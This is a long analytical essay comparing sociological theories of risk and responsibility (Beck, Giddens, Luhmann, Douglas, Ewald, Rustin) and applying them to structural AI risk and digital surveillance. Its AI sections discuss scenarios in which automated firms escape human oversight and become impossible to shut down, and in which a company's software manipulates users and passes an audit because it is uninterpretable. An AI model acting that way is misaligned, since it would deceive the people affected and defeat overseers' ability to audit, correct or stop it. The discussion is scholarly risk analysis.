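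A textbook summary from McGraw Hill lists three processes that keep Giddens's juggernaut of modernity moving. Social relationships stretch over greater distances and spans of time. Disembedding lifts them out of local settings, chiefly through money and expert systems, so that an investor can own a factory in a town he has never visited. Reflexivity, Giddens's name for the constant revision of practices, keeps institutions changing. Giddens also describes arenas where participants have to outguess one another, such as investment markets and the nuclear arms race. The outcomes affect many people who never took part, which is one reason the juggernaut image suits competition between AI companies.

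Generation Online's *A pint of Giddens*, an exasperated reader's notes on the book, lists Giddens's reasons for thinking that people can't fully control the engine. Systems have design faults, and their operators make mistakes. The most important reasons are that actions have unintended consequences and that knowledge of society changes the society it describes. In one of his examples, couples who know how common divorce is may marry later or not at all, so the next generation will not behave like the one in the statistics. Better engineering and training would reduce the faults and mistakes, but no amount of research could end that circularity. Giddens adds that power is very unequal and that more knowledge doesn't settle which values people should choose.

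Giddens opposes fatalism just as strongly. He understands its appeal, because a vague feeling that things will take their own course relieves people of a worry that would otherwise paralyse them. Others respond with faith in science or with black humour. He recommends "radical engagement", organizing against the sources of danger in the belief that people can reduce them.

Giddens leaves room for only modest steering. He proposes "utopian realism", in which people describe better futures, since spreading such ideas may help bring them about, but tie them to changes that existing institutions make possible. Reformers will often need help from people who already hold power. They also have to think strategically, because good intentions can be dangerous where nuclear deterrence is concerned. Success would never be final, since people would still know how to build nuclear weapons, for example,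 even if governments scrapped them all.

Giddens's weakest claim here, made in 1990, is that no specific individuals or groups are responsible for the gravest global risks or can be made to "set things right". Generation Online complains that he treats nuclear war almost as a matter of fate and pays little attention to the political conflicts that produced the weapons. The complaint is fair, because governments ordered those weapons and decided where to aim them. By 1998 Giddens was making the more defensible claim that people do create such risks, but nobody holds those people to account.

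### Where Giddens parts from Beck

Beck looked for much of the new politics outside parliament. He used "subpolitics" for decisions that shape society but are made in places such as firms and laboratories, and according to McGraw Hill he thought such groups more likely than governments to lead in dealing with risk. Giddens had some sympathy with this view in 1990, when he called social movements the main vehicle of radical engagement. But in the 1998 lecture, given a year after Tony Blair's Labour Party won office, he insisted that the politics of risk could not unfold completely outside parliament. He argued that social movements and interest groups cannot reconcile different interests or balance one risk against another.

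This is a difficulty for subpolitics. Campaigners who stop a nuclear power station don't have to answer for the smoke if a coal-fired one replaces it, whereas a government may have to answer for both. But Giddens concedes that technological change lies outside the democratic system and that no institutions exist to monitor it. So he is asking parliaments to do a job they had not yet done. In Beck's cases, governments had helped set the limits that let pollution continue.

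Giddens also values innovation more than Beck does. He observes that we admire people who take risks successfully in exploration, business or mountaineering. He finds it remarkable that writers on environmental risk and writers on financial risk ignore one another. Beck's *Risk Society* and Peter Bernstein's *Against the Gods*, two of the most influential books on risk in the decade before the lecture, don't refer to each other. Giddens thinks a good welfare state should help people take risks, such as leaving benefits for a job or getting out of a violent relationship. For similar reasons, he gives precaution only qualified support and says we may quite often need to be bold in backing new science.

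These examples blur the distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on others, which matters a great deal for responsibility. Risk-taking is easier to admire when the person who takes the risk also bears the loss. The mountaineer mostly risks his own life, and the woman who leaves a violent husband makes a decision about hers. A manufacturer who releases a new chemical takes the profit and exposes other people to the danger.

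This explains the difference in tone between Beck and Giddens. Beck wrote in *Risk Society* that people in such a society no longer hope to attain something good and want only to prevent the worst. Giddens, who compared modernity to a juggernaut, thought that riding it could often be exhilarating. But he held in the same book that where a risk threatens millions of lives, minimizing the danger must be the overriding goal, which is close to Beck's position. Giddens's later advice to be bold requires recognizing such risks in advance, which people often can't do by his own account of manufactured risk.

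## The critics' case that responsibility is assigned, not lost

Beck and Giddens write as though modern institutions lose track of responsibility. Several of their critics reply that people always assign it to somebody. The critics disagree about who assigns it and whether those blamed deserve it.

### Luhmann on risk and danger

Luhmann based his theory of risk on how people attribute possible losses. He argued that nobody can choose safety over risk, because no decision is completely safe. He therefore contrasted risk with danger, rather than with safety as engineers commonly do. In *Risk and Security*, Kaufmann and Wichum (2016) explain that a possible loss is a **risk** for people who attribute it to their own decision and a **danger** for people who attribute it to something or someone else. (They translate the German word for danger as "threat".) The outside cause may be a storm, but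 it may also be another person's decision.

Suppose a company builds a power station by the sea and chooses the height of its sea wall. Flooding is a risk for the company, which could have built a higher wall, but a danger for a family nearby, who had no say. This is true even if both have read the same estimate of how often large waves occur. Luhmann thought people's willingness to accept a possible loss depends heavily on whether it is a risk or a danger to them, and that the conflict gets worse when those in danger know that for somebody else it is only a risk. Iguchi, in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, calls this "attribution conflict" and uses the idea to analyse the dispute over who was responsible for the Fukushima accident.

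Attributions also change with hindsight. Nobody who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants imagined that they would thin the ozone layer, but people now see the thinning as the result of a decision. Luhmann adds that people can also treat a failure to act as a decision once it is clear what somebody should have done. In early modern Europe, people could blame a failed venture on the goddess Fortuna instead of on whoever had decided on it. People in modern societies have largely given up that excuse and attribute more and more of their losses to decisions.

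So far, this suggests that a modern society should have more culprits than an older one. But Luhmann also accepts much of Beck's case. He says that the effects of many decisions can accumulate until an ecosystem passes a threshold, though no single decision made the difference. People can then no longer sort the harm into risks and dangers, and legal liability stops working because it needs an obvious cause. Luhmann blames the ecological crisis on the division of modern society into separate systems, such as law, science and the economy, with no centre that controls them all, rather than on greedy firms or weak politicians.

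This is close to organized irresponsibility, and Luhmann and Beck differ mainly on what to do about it. Luhmann thought that demands for central control overburdened politics, and later recommended temporary agreements between those who decide and those affected. Beck's best reply is that the two groups do not negotiate as equals. When the company says the wave was an extraordinary natural event and the family says the wall was too low, the company has the engineers and the measurements to support its account. Luhmann's distinction describes the disagreement well, but it doesn't explain why one side's attribution usually prevails. Beck tried to explain that with his concept of relations of definition.

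### Douglas on blame

The British anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people in every society tend to blame misfortunes such as sickness and famine on conduct that breaks the society's rules. This discourages rule-breaking and gives people a target for their resentment. Blame therefore helps preserve the existing order, whether or not the person blamed caused the harm.

Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to pollution and nuclear power in *Risk and Culture* (1982), four years before Beck's book appeared in German. They classified ways of life by how strongly a group controls its members and how much fixed ranks and roles divide them. People in close-knit, egalitarian groups tended to fear environmental disaster, because the fear justified restrictions on businesses they thought produced inequality. Individualists and defenders of hierarchy tended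 to play down the same dangers, because restrictions threatened markets and established authorities. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of this tradition, describes judgements about danger as part of a debate about rights to know, justice for the people likely to suffer, and blame.

The British herbicide dispute fits this theory well. When the advisory committee said the product was safe if workers used it correctly, it implied that a worker who fell ill had probably used it wrongly. Beck would say that nobody answers for the injury, but Douglas's theory suggests that the workers get the blame, which suits the committee and the manufacturer because neither has to change anything.

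Survey evidence gives the theory some support. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, found that measures of people's cultural outlooks correlated with how much they worried about environmental disaster, foreign aggression, social disorder and market breakdown. Critics answer that the outlooks explain only a modest part of the differences in people's worries, and that the theory is circular. If researchers classify a woman as egalitarian partly because she distrusts industry, for example, they learn little from finding that she fears industrial pollution.

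Beck could accept most of this and still defend his thesis. Douglas explains whom people blame, while Beck asks whether the people who produced a danger have to answer for it. If the blame falls on farm workers, those people can escape accountability however much blame there is. Beck could add that a herbicide is equally toxic whoever people choose to blame. Douglas's theory is more of a problem for Beck's hopes of reform. If people choose culprits to protect their way of life, new rules of proof may change who wins in court without making the public's choice of culprit any fairer.

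### Can insurers cover a catastrophe?

Ewald, whose history of insurance Beck used, held that nothing is a risk in itself and that insurers turn an event into a risk by how they analyse it. If so, no hazard is permanently uninsurable, because insurers can rewrite the contract, share the losses among themselves or bring in the government. The sociologists Pat O'Malley and Mitchell Dean developed related arguments about government. Businesses and states have long dealt with uncertainty through judgement, contracts and precaution as well as statistics, so they can still act when they lack data. In *Against Beck* (2006), the philosophers Campbell and Currie say more bluntly that Beck does not understand some basics of the insurance industry.

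Terrorism is a good test of who is right. Beck counted it among the dangers of world risk society, and *World at Risk* describes such dangers as delocalized, incalculable and non-compensable. He had raised largely the same objections to insuring reactors. On his theory, insurers should have refused to cover terrorism.

American insurers covered terrorism before 11 September 2001 but had barely thought about how likely an attack was. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, explain that property policies originally listed the causes of loss they covered, but over time came to cover every cause they did not specifically exclude. Insurers considered terrorism too unlikely to justify changing their premiums or reserves, and they did not exclude it. After the attacks, many had to pay. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*,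 found that the system compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers and the government then reorganized the market so that cover continued in many contexts. They concluded that this challenges many of Beck's claims about insurability.

Insurers' behavior after disasters is also weaker evidence for Beck than he supposed. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Check Rearview Mirror On Terrorism Risks* (2002), the British market for terrorism cover disappeared after an IRA bomb in London's financial district in 1993, but insurers also cut back after Hurricanes Andrew and Iniki and the Northridge earthquake in California. Hurricanes and earthquakes are the usual examples of external risk. Insurers may therefore refuse cover because a recent loss has alarmed them, so a refusal doesn't show that the danger is of a new kind.

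The American government's response to terrorism risk helps both sides. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers and the federal government share the insured losses from an attack. According to a Cato Institute article (2005), the scheme covers up to $100 billion for attacks on American soil by foreign interests. Congress meant it to last three years, but Bougen, in *The ‘Becoming’ Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US*, reports that Congress extended it by two years in 2005 and by another seven in 2007. Ewald's followers can point out that a supposedly uninsurable danger was insured for more than a decade.

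Beck's reply is that taxpayers had to back it. Bougen (2009) grants that the act "might appear to confirm" Beck's thesis, since insurers could not and would not cover terrorism without federal money. Pendell and Azano, in *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?*, quote Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who told Congress in October 2001 that taxpayers may sometimes have to reinsure the costs of extreme violence. A year after the attacks, the secretary general of the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, wrote that society has to bear the ultimate uninsurable risk, according to the legal information service i-law. The $100 billion limit also supports Beck, because if an attack caused $150 billion of insured losses, at least $50 billion would fall outside the scheme.

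Part of the dispute is about the word "uninsurable". O'Donovan, in an article on climate risk and the welfare state, separates several meanings. In one, private companies cannot insure against the collapse of markets because the collapse would probably leave them unable to pay claims. A government might still be able to insure against it. Beck is wrong if he means that nobody can insure such dangers, but the American scheme supports the narrower claim that private insurers cannot carry the worst losses alone.

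The scheme shows less about responsibility, because everyone knew that terrorists had carried out the attacks. It shows only that a state can arrange payment without making the payer answerable for the harm. In a dangerous industry, that could worsen Beck's problem. If the state promises to cover a reactor operator's largest losses, victims are more likely to be paid, but the operator has less reason to prevent an accident. Insurers can also choose whom to leave out. Ericson and Doyle found that insurers' decisions about uncertain dangers create shortages of cover and new forms of inequality.

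### Decisions with owners

The sociologist Michael Rustin reviewed *Risk Society* in *Dissent* in 1994, under the title *Incomplete Modernity*. He admires the book's scope but complains that Beck treats modernization as driven by its own logic. Beck criticizes a way of thinking he calls technoscientific rationality, whereas Rustin would criticize the corporations that pay for it. Corporations decide which technologies to deploy for their own purposes, and the right to property, which Beck hardly mentions, lets them do so. Rustin also attributes most of the changes Beck describes in families, work and politics to markets moving into parts of life that had resisted them.

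Rustin's argument suggests a different reading of Beck's farming example, in which everyone seemed to be a cause and so nobody was. Beck himself says the farmers had little choice. The directors of a chemical company had more choice about what to sell, and its shareholders received the profits. If a writer blames "modernity" for the damage, farmers and shareholders seem to be in the same position. Mythen (2005) similarly argues in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* that Beck overlooks how talk about risk can serve dominant interests.

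Rustin doubts Beck's remedies for the same reason. Beck puts his hopes in independent courts, a critical press and citizens' groups, and suggests a "medical parliament" to debate new medical technologies. Rustin approves of these, but he isn't sure they are strong enough to counter global capital once trade unions and mass parties have lost their strength. He suggests that if individual states are also too weak, only cooperation between them may be enough.

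Beck has a good answer in Chernobyl. The Soviet state owned the reactor, so private capital can't explain why it was built or why it exploded. Rustin could reply that the officials who controlled the plant were effectively its owners. That would preserve his point that identifiable people make the decisions, but he would have to give up the idea that capital in particular drives those decisions.

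The Altenstadt glassworks is another difficulty for Rustin, because the trial ended without a conviction even though talk of modernity was not hiding the polluter. Rustin is better at explaining who gains from a danger and who has the power to stop it, but Beck explains why victims who already know this may still lose their case.

### Is the theory testable?

Critics also complain that Beck and Giddens use "risk" as a metaphor for modern life in general. Giddens liked to ask audiences what mad cow disease, the trader Nick Leeson, global warming and worries about falling sperm counts had in common, and his answer was risk. In *The Rise of Risk* (2003), the sociologist David Garland argues that Beck and Giddens share little more than the word "risk" with Douglas, Ewald, legal economists and the psychologists who study how people choose under uncertainty. Using the same word for Leeson's hidden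 losses and mad cow disease does not mean that they have similar causes or that the same reforms would prevent both.

*Against Beck* adds that Beck tries to equate risk with the perception of risk. If they were the same, nobody could be wrong about how dangerous something is. Campbell and Currie assume that risk combines probability with harm and exists whether or not people believe in it. Some risk theorists reject these assumptions, but Beck himself needs something like the second, because the parents of children with pseudo-croup had a case only if the air really was making their children ill.

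The theory is also hard to falsify. If a court convicts nobody, Beck's supporters can call it organized irresponsibility. If it convicts one manager, they can say, as Galantino does of ThyssenKrupp, that everyone else's share has been left out. If lawsuits multiply, Giddens can explain that too. The argument about insurance has the same weakness, since Beck's supporters could count both the insurers' withdrawal and the government's rescue in his favour.

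Beck could reply that a single case seldom refutes a broad theory of society. He would defend the theory better by saying in advance what it rules out for a particular kind of harm, and his rivals would have to do the same. The table shows one way to turn each position into a prediction that could fail.

| Position | What happens to blame after a harm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
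| Beck | Accusations fail for lack of proof or because the producer kept within legal limits | Victims regularly win against producers under the existing rules |
| Luhmann | Those affected blame the people who decided, who point to outside causes | The two groups usually agree on the cause |
| Douglas | Each group blames whoever threatens its way of life | Groups with opposed outlooks regularly blame the same people |
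| Ewald, O'Malley and Dean | Insurers and officials expect people and firms to take more precautions, and blame those who did not | Insurers and officials pay for losses without asking anyone to change their behaviour |
| Rustin | People blame workers or "technology" while owners keep their profits and control | Owners regularly lose profits or control |

All of these predictions could come true after a single chemical leak. Residents might blame the company while the company blames a careless worker. The insurer might pay and then demand better valves, and the owners might keep their profits because no court finds enough proof against them. Researchers would learn more by comparing cases that differ in one important respect. Beck's examples from Germany and Japan come close to such a comparison. Private firms polluted in both countries, but the Japanese judges accepted looser proof. If the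 cases were otherwise similar, the difference supports Beck's emphasis on rules of proof, since private ownership alone can't explain why the Japanese victims won.

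## The case for AI harm without a culpable actor

Researchers studying the dangers of AI reached a problem much like Beck's by a different route. In the late 2010s they usually sorted those dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI for a bad purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. An accident means a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that some harm fits neither category. They proposed a "structural perspective", which looks at how AI changes the conditions under which people compete, and how those conditions affect what people do with AI.

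### Looking further back than the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who look only for misuse or accidents tend to focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. This focus also limits the remedies to punishing the culprit, restricting obviously dangerous tools or writing ethical guidelines for engineers.

The European railways before the First World War illustrate how a technology can contribute to harm without failing or being misused. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example doesn't prove the idea.

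Someone who explains a harm as misuse assumes that it would have been much less likely if the culprit had lacked the motive or the means. Someone who explains it as an accident assumes that a more careful engineer would have made it much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

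AI could make nuclear crises more dangerous. Deterrence depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's submarines and missiles, the second might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The war that followed might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how plausible this is. They also mention monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy as harms that could arise without any accident or obvious misuse.

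The pressure can also run the other way, with competition affecting how an AI system is designed. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The pressure explains why competent people took such a risk but doesn't show that they had no choice, so the case is a poor example of harm without a culpable actor.

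### Sorting harm by who answers for it

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) base their classification of AI harms on accountability. The first question in their decision tree is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the AI technology that did the harm. If there is no such group, they call the case "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, they classify the case by what its members expected and intended. The harm may have been bigger or worse than the creators expected, or the creators may have foreseen it and accepted it as a side effect of making money, which Critch and Russell call willful indifference. The remaining classes cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon.

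The 2010 "flash crash" is a real example of diffused responsibility. Trading algorithms belonging to many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" shows how a similar process could become permanent. Competing firms sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and soon software and robots can do almost any job. Goods become cheaper, the quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. A few companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their automated rivals' prices and fall behind.

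Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way. Eventually they can supply all their own needs. Auditors learn little because the companies keep few records a person could follow, and even worried board members can't tell whether their own firms still serve human interests. By the time people are sure that the companies don't, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down, and the companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

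Nobody in the story wants this to happen, and each customer and manager has a sensible reason for the next step. But because the story is fiction, it can show only that the steps are consistent with one another. The step most open to doubt is that people fail to agree on when to slow down, even as the danger grows. Critch and Russell support it by pointing to fossil fuels and tobacco, industries that people built and then found very hard to regulate. But they attribute part of that difficulty to interference by the oil companies, and a company that obstructs its regulator is a familiar kind of culpable actor.

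### Losing influence and losing resilience

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general argument for the same worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so even a selfish ruler has had to keep enough of them fed, educated and cooperative.

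If AI takes over people's work, companies and governments need people less. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so their preferences have less influence on what companies produce. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills or worry about their votes. If it also automates its police and administration, it no longer depends on officials who might refuse an order.

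Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy can merely move the problem. Suppose a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income. That would protect people from poverty, but they would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Meanwhile, the firms could spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. All this can happen without AI systems plotting against anybody, because companies, officials and consumers only have to follow their own incentives, and those who hold out lose ground to the rest.

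Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments care less about people they don't need. Their main evidence is that governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the argument but doesn't settle it. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

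The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is concerned with lost resilience more than with lost influence. She contrasts the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system destroys or cripples humanity in one decisive event, with an "accumulative" one that unfolds as follows:

1. Many separate AI systems cause local problems, such as fake news, data theft or unemployment.
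2. The problems spread through particular groups of connected institutions.
3. They make one another worse. For example, governments respond to unrest with surveillance, which provokes more unrest.
4. Institutions become less able to recover, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings about an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

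Kasirzadeh's scenario has plenty of culprits, since somebody presumably launched the cyberattack and other people made the fabricated videos. But none of them is responsible for the fragility that turned a serious crime into the end of a civilization. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires neither a criminal nor a crash. In its milder versions, the economy grows and crime falls while people gradually lose the ability to change anything.

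Both scenarios are speculative, but similar feedback can begin in an ordinary office. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, considers governments and companies that ask language models for help with strategy. Because these questions are difficult, staff may not notice a bad answer for a long time, so they trust the model too much and check it less. Other organizations assume a widely used tool is good and adopt it too, until many of them are making the same mistake. As of 2024, Pilditch saw no evidence that these tools were better than people at such reasoning. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but staff might also become less practised at catching the rest.

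### How far this matches Beck's side effects

These authors seem to have reached their conclusions without Beck. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither him nor Giddens, although they call for more social scientists to work on AI. Critch and Russell cite neither. Kasirzadeh doesn't either, though she does cite an article by Mitchell Dean on calculable and incalculable risk. Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens once, not for his work on risk but for *The Constitution of Society* (1984), his general theory of how people's actions and social systems shape each other.

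The resemblance is closest where the harm comes from a product's success. The pesticides Beck discussed raised yields, and the management software in "The Production Web" raises profits. In both cases the product spreads because it works, and the damage spreads with it. Kasirzadeh's scenario fits less well because part of the damage comes from failures, namely hacked devices and errors in AI systems. Chernobyl was an awkward example for Beck because it was also a failure.

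Like Beck's side effects, structural AI harms are unintended. But Beck's side effects usually came to light only after people had fallen ill, whereas researchers have described structural AI risks before most of the harm has occurred. If the harm comes, developers may be able to say it was unintended but will find it harder to claim it was unforeseeable.

Beck and the writers on AI use similar examples of **slow accumulation**. Beck imagined poisoners who each kept below the permitted dose. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which can damage people's mental health over time though no single meal contains enough to notice. Kasirzadeh compares AI disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions. Doctors can measure lead in a patient's blood, but there is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have lost over their economy or government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share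 of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

The likeness is weaker on **failure of attribution**. For Beck, the rules of proof often protect a polluter whom everyone can identify. Critch and Russell come closest to this in a story about a single company, which they classify as willful indifference rather than diffused responsibility. Through automated experiments, the company's software learns to win users by getting them to cause each other problems that only its products can solve. Employees complain, and one arranges an outside audit. The auditors can't interpret the system, and no regulation requires the company to make it interpretable, so they find no fault. Beck would have counted the missing regulation among the relations of definition. In the production web, by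 contrast, better rules of proof might show exactly what each company did and still not reveal one whose conduct explains the outcome.

### What Beck's account lacks

Competition plays a larger part in structural AI risk than in Beck's theory. His farmers felt forced to use more fertilizer, but the authorities who governed them could have restricted the chemicals for everybody. Rival states have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the speed. An adversary could reason in the same way. Giddens's remarks on the nuclear arms race are closer to this situation than Beck's farming example.

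Unlike a pesticide, an AI system can make decisions, but it need not be at fault for the harm. Kulveit and colleagues stress that their scenario works even if every AI system does what its user asked. It matters more whom the systems replace. Even the employees Beck described, who do harm without feeling responsible for it, can become uneasy, leak a document or refuse to continue. A company that automates their jobs loses those occasional refusals unless somebody has designed the software to refuse in the same circumstances.

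Beck knew that damage could be irreversible, but the people in his cases could still organize, protest and vote in response. In gradual disempowerment, people lose the means to respond as the harm develops, so by the time they recognize it, their votes and protests may no longer have much effect.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are least plausible in how they treat resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that they describe a society heading for catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and give reasons why it might fail. But Jedlička is right that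 predicting failure takes more than showing that companies and governments have an incentive to continue, since Beck's polluters had such incentives too and some of them still had to change their factories.

Beck's actors also differ in that each could have prevented some of the harm alone. In the invented town with ten factories, closing any one of them would have spared 50 people, even though nobody could say which 50. Now suppose five companies dominate an economy, and people lose control of it once three of them operate without human managers. All five automate. If one had refused, the other four would still have gone ahead, and people would still have lost control. Each company can truthfully say that its decision made no difference, although any three of them could have prevented the harm by refusing together.

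The factory owner caused a harm that the courts fail to attribute to him. The head of one of the five companies has a better defence, because no company acting alone could have changed the outcome. But the companies could still have acted differently. Each could have refused, though it might have gone bankrupt, and all of them could have looked for an agreement.

### Is "structural" an alibi?

Calling a harm "structural" can therefore become a way to avoid responsibility. An executive who says that competition left the company no choice sounds like Beck's farmer, but usually has more money, better information and far more influence over the rules. Rustin made a similar complaint about the word "modernity". Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through, but people also decided to build the technology.

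*No One to Blame* (2026) gives some support to this suspicion. It sorts the conditions that prevent accountability for AI into nine categories. One is the dilution of responsibility among teams and levels of an organization. Another includes cases where people or organizations actively shift blame to others. When an investigator finds no culprit, it may therefore be because someone worked to avoid being held accountable.

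Critch and Russell's decision tree has a related weakness. Its first question is whether there is one unified group of creators, and the question of what the creators expected comes up only if the answer is yes. Suppose ten companies each know that their products are jointly causing harm and carry on for the money. One such company on its own would count as willfully indifferent, but the ten together would be classified under diffusion of responsibility, regardless of what they knew.

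Defenders of the structural view can reply that it was never meant to excuse anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer it as an addition to questions about misuse and accidents. In the Uber case, an inquiry that asked about pressure would still examine the engineers' responsibility, along with that of the managers who created the pressure and the lawmakers who could have reduced it through regulation and liability.

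The reply works best inside a single country, where a legislature can bind all the competitors at once. The excuse is stronger between countries, but it still has limits, since governments have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

One way to judge a company's claim that competition kept it from slowing down is to look at whether it supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals. A company that supports such rules can fairly say that it could not slow down alone, but one that lobbies against them has helped to create the constraint it cites in its defence. Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies building AI have an incentive to oppose some kinds of regulation for the sake of future profits.

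## How sociologists have applied the theory to AI since 2015

The AI researchers who described structural risk did not draw on Beck's work. Some sociologists started with an existing theory of risk and applied it to surveillance, neural networks and hiring software. Beck was among the first. He died on 1 January 2015, before finishing *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), which his wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, completed with John Thompson and Albert Gröber. The book has a chapter on digital risk, a subject Beck had also discussed in an essay and an interview.

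### A danger that does not hurt

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much of the world's digital communication the agency monitored. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck argued that Snowden had exposed a new kind of global risk, the danger that states and digital companies together gain so much control over information that people lose their privacy and freedom.

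Chernobyl and Fukushima set off public arguments about nuclear power because reactors had visibly failed. Beck thought the equivalent catastrophe for digital technology, complete surveillance, would normally happen without anyone noticing. "The violation of our freedom does not hurt," he wrote. It causes no disease or flood, and social media users experience the technology as an extension of themselves.

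This alters Beck's theory more than he acknowledged. People couldn't sense the pollutants in his earlier cases either, but some eventually fell ill, which gave them a reason to organize. Someone whose emails an agency has copied has no symptoms, so the usual first step towards public recognition is missing. In this case, it took a leak from inside the agency to replace it.

Beck also argued that the institutions meant to protect freedom "fail, even if they work". Germany's constitution guarantees the secrecy of post and telecommunications, and Europe has courts, parliaments and data protection officers to enforce such rights. Even if these institutions do their jobs well, their powers are largely territorial, while the surveillance is global. Beck added that citizens can't rely on their own governments either, since governments run the surveillance with the companies' help.

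The NSA case fits Beck's theory badly in one respect. He classed the digital freedom risk among the collateral effects of successful modernization, but the NSA collected the data on purpose. In EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), he recalled NSA representatives telling Congress that looking for a needle in a haystack had not been very effective, so they had decided to take the whole haystack. Beck called this a revolutionary decision and added that the individuals responsible "don't feel accountable for their actions". But people who knowingly make such a decision can be blamed in the ordinary way, and abuse of state power explains most of what the agency did. Beck's theory better explains why so few people objected before the leak and why national safeguards did not prevent the surveillance.

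To address this, he wanted a global human right to data protection, and suggested requiring the major digital companies to accept a whistleblowers' union and a professional duty of resistance. He thought little of telling people to encrypt their messages, because that leaves each person to solve a global problem alone. Snowden gave him some hope, since a single employee had shaken the whole system.

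In *The Metamorphosis of the World*, Beck hoped that disasters would shock people into reform. Mythen's review article of the same title reports that Beck now gave the media a much larger role, because he thought global risks stayed invisible until images made people see them. Mythen finds this overstated, because a few owners control much of the news and outsiders can manipulate social media on a large scale. Surveillance is an especially hard case for Beck's hope, because it leaves no visible damage, such as a ruined reactor, to photograph.

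Some people have noticed surveillance without a leak, however. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Towards a Beckian approach to social movements*, studies football supporters who campaign against surveillance. He combines the digital freedom risk with subpolitics, Beck's idea of politics outside parliament. Researchers had mostly used subpolitics to study environmental protest, and Ludvigsen argues that it also shows how a new risk can give movements power over governments and companies. But a history of civil liberties campaigns would explain much of the supporters' behaviour without Beck. The case is more useful as a correction to Beck, because it suggests that whether people notice surveillance depends partly on where they encounter it. Supporters encounter it as a group and already have organizations to object through.

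The sociologist Deborah Lupton extended Beck's vocabulary to digital technology in a handbook chapter, *Digital risk society* (2016). In another 2016 text, which Ludvigsen quotes, she wrote that digital freedom risks "require continuing attention from critical social researchers". Most later work shifted from secret services to the software that companies and public offices use every day.

### Connected systems and unknown failures

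Dean Curran, who had earlier applied Beck to finance, uses the term "systemic digital risk" for danger that arises because digital systems are interconnected. In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals each run their own scheduling software, and each program has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest. About ten hospitals will have a failure in a typical year, and their patients can go elsewhere. If all 1,000 instead rely on one cloud service with the same 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten hospital failures a year, but in most years there will be none, and about once a century all 1,000 will fail together.

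An inspector visiting only one hospital would find the same 1% risk in both situations. Beck similarly criticized safety assessments that looked at one pollutant at a time. Each hospital may also have chosen the cloud service sensibly, because it was cheap and reliable. Engineers call such a service a single point of failure, and financial regulators have long worried about systemic risk. Beck's theory adds the question of who must answer for the connections between hospitals when each is responsible only for its own purchase.

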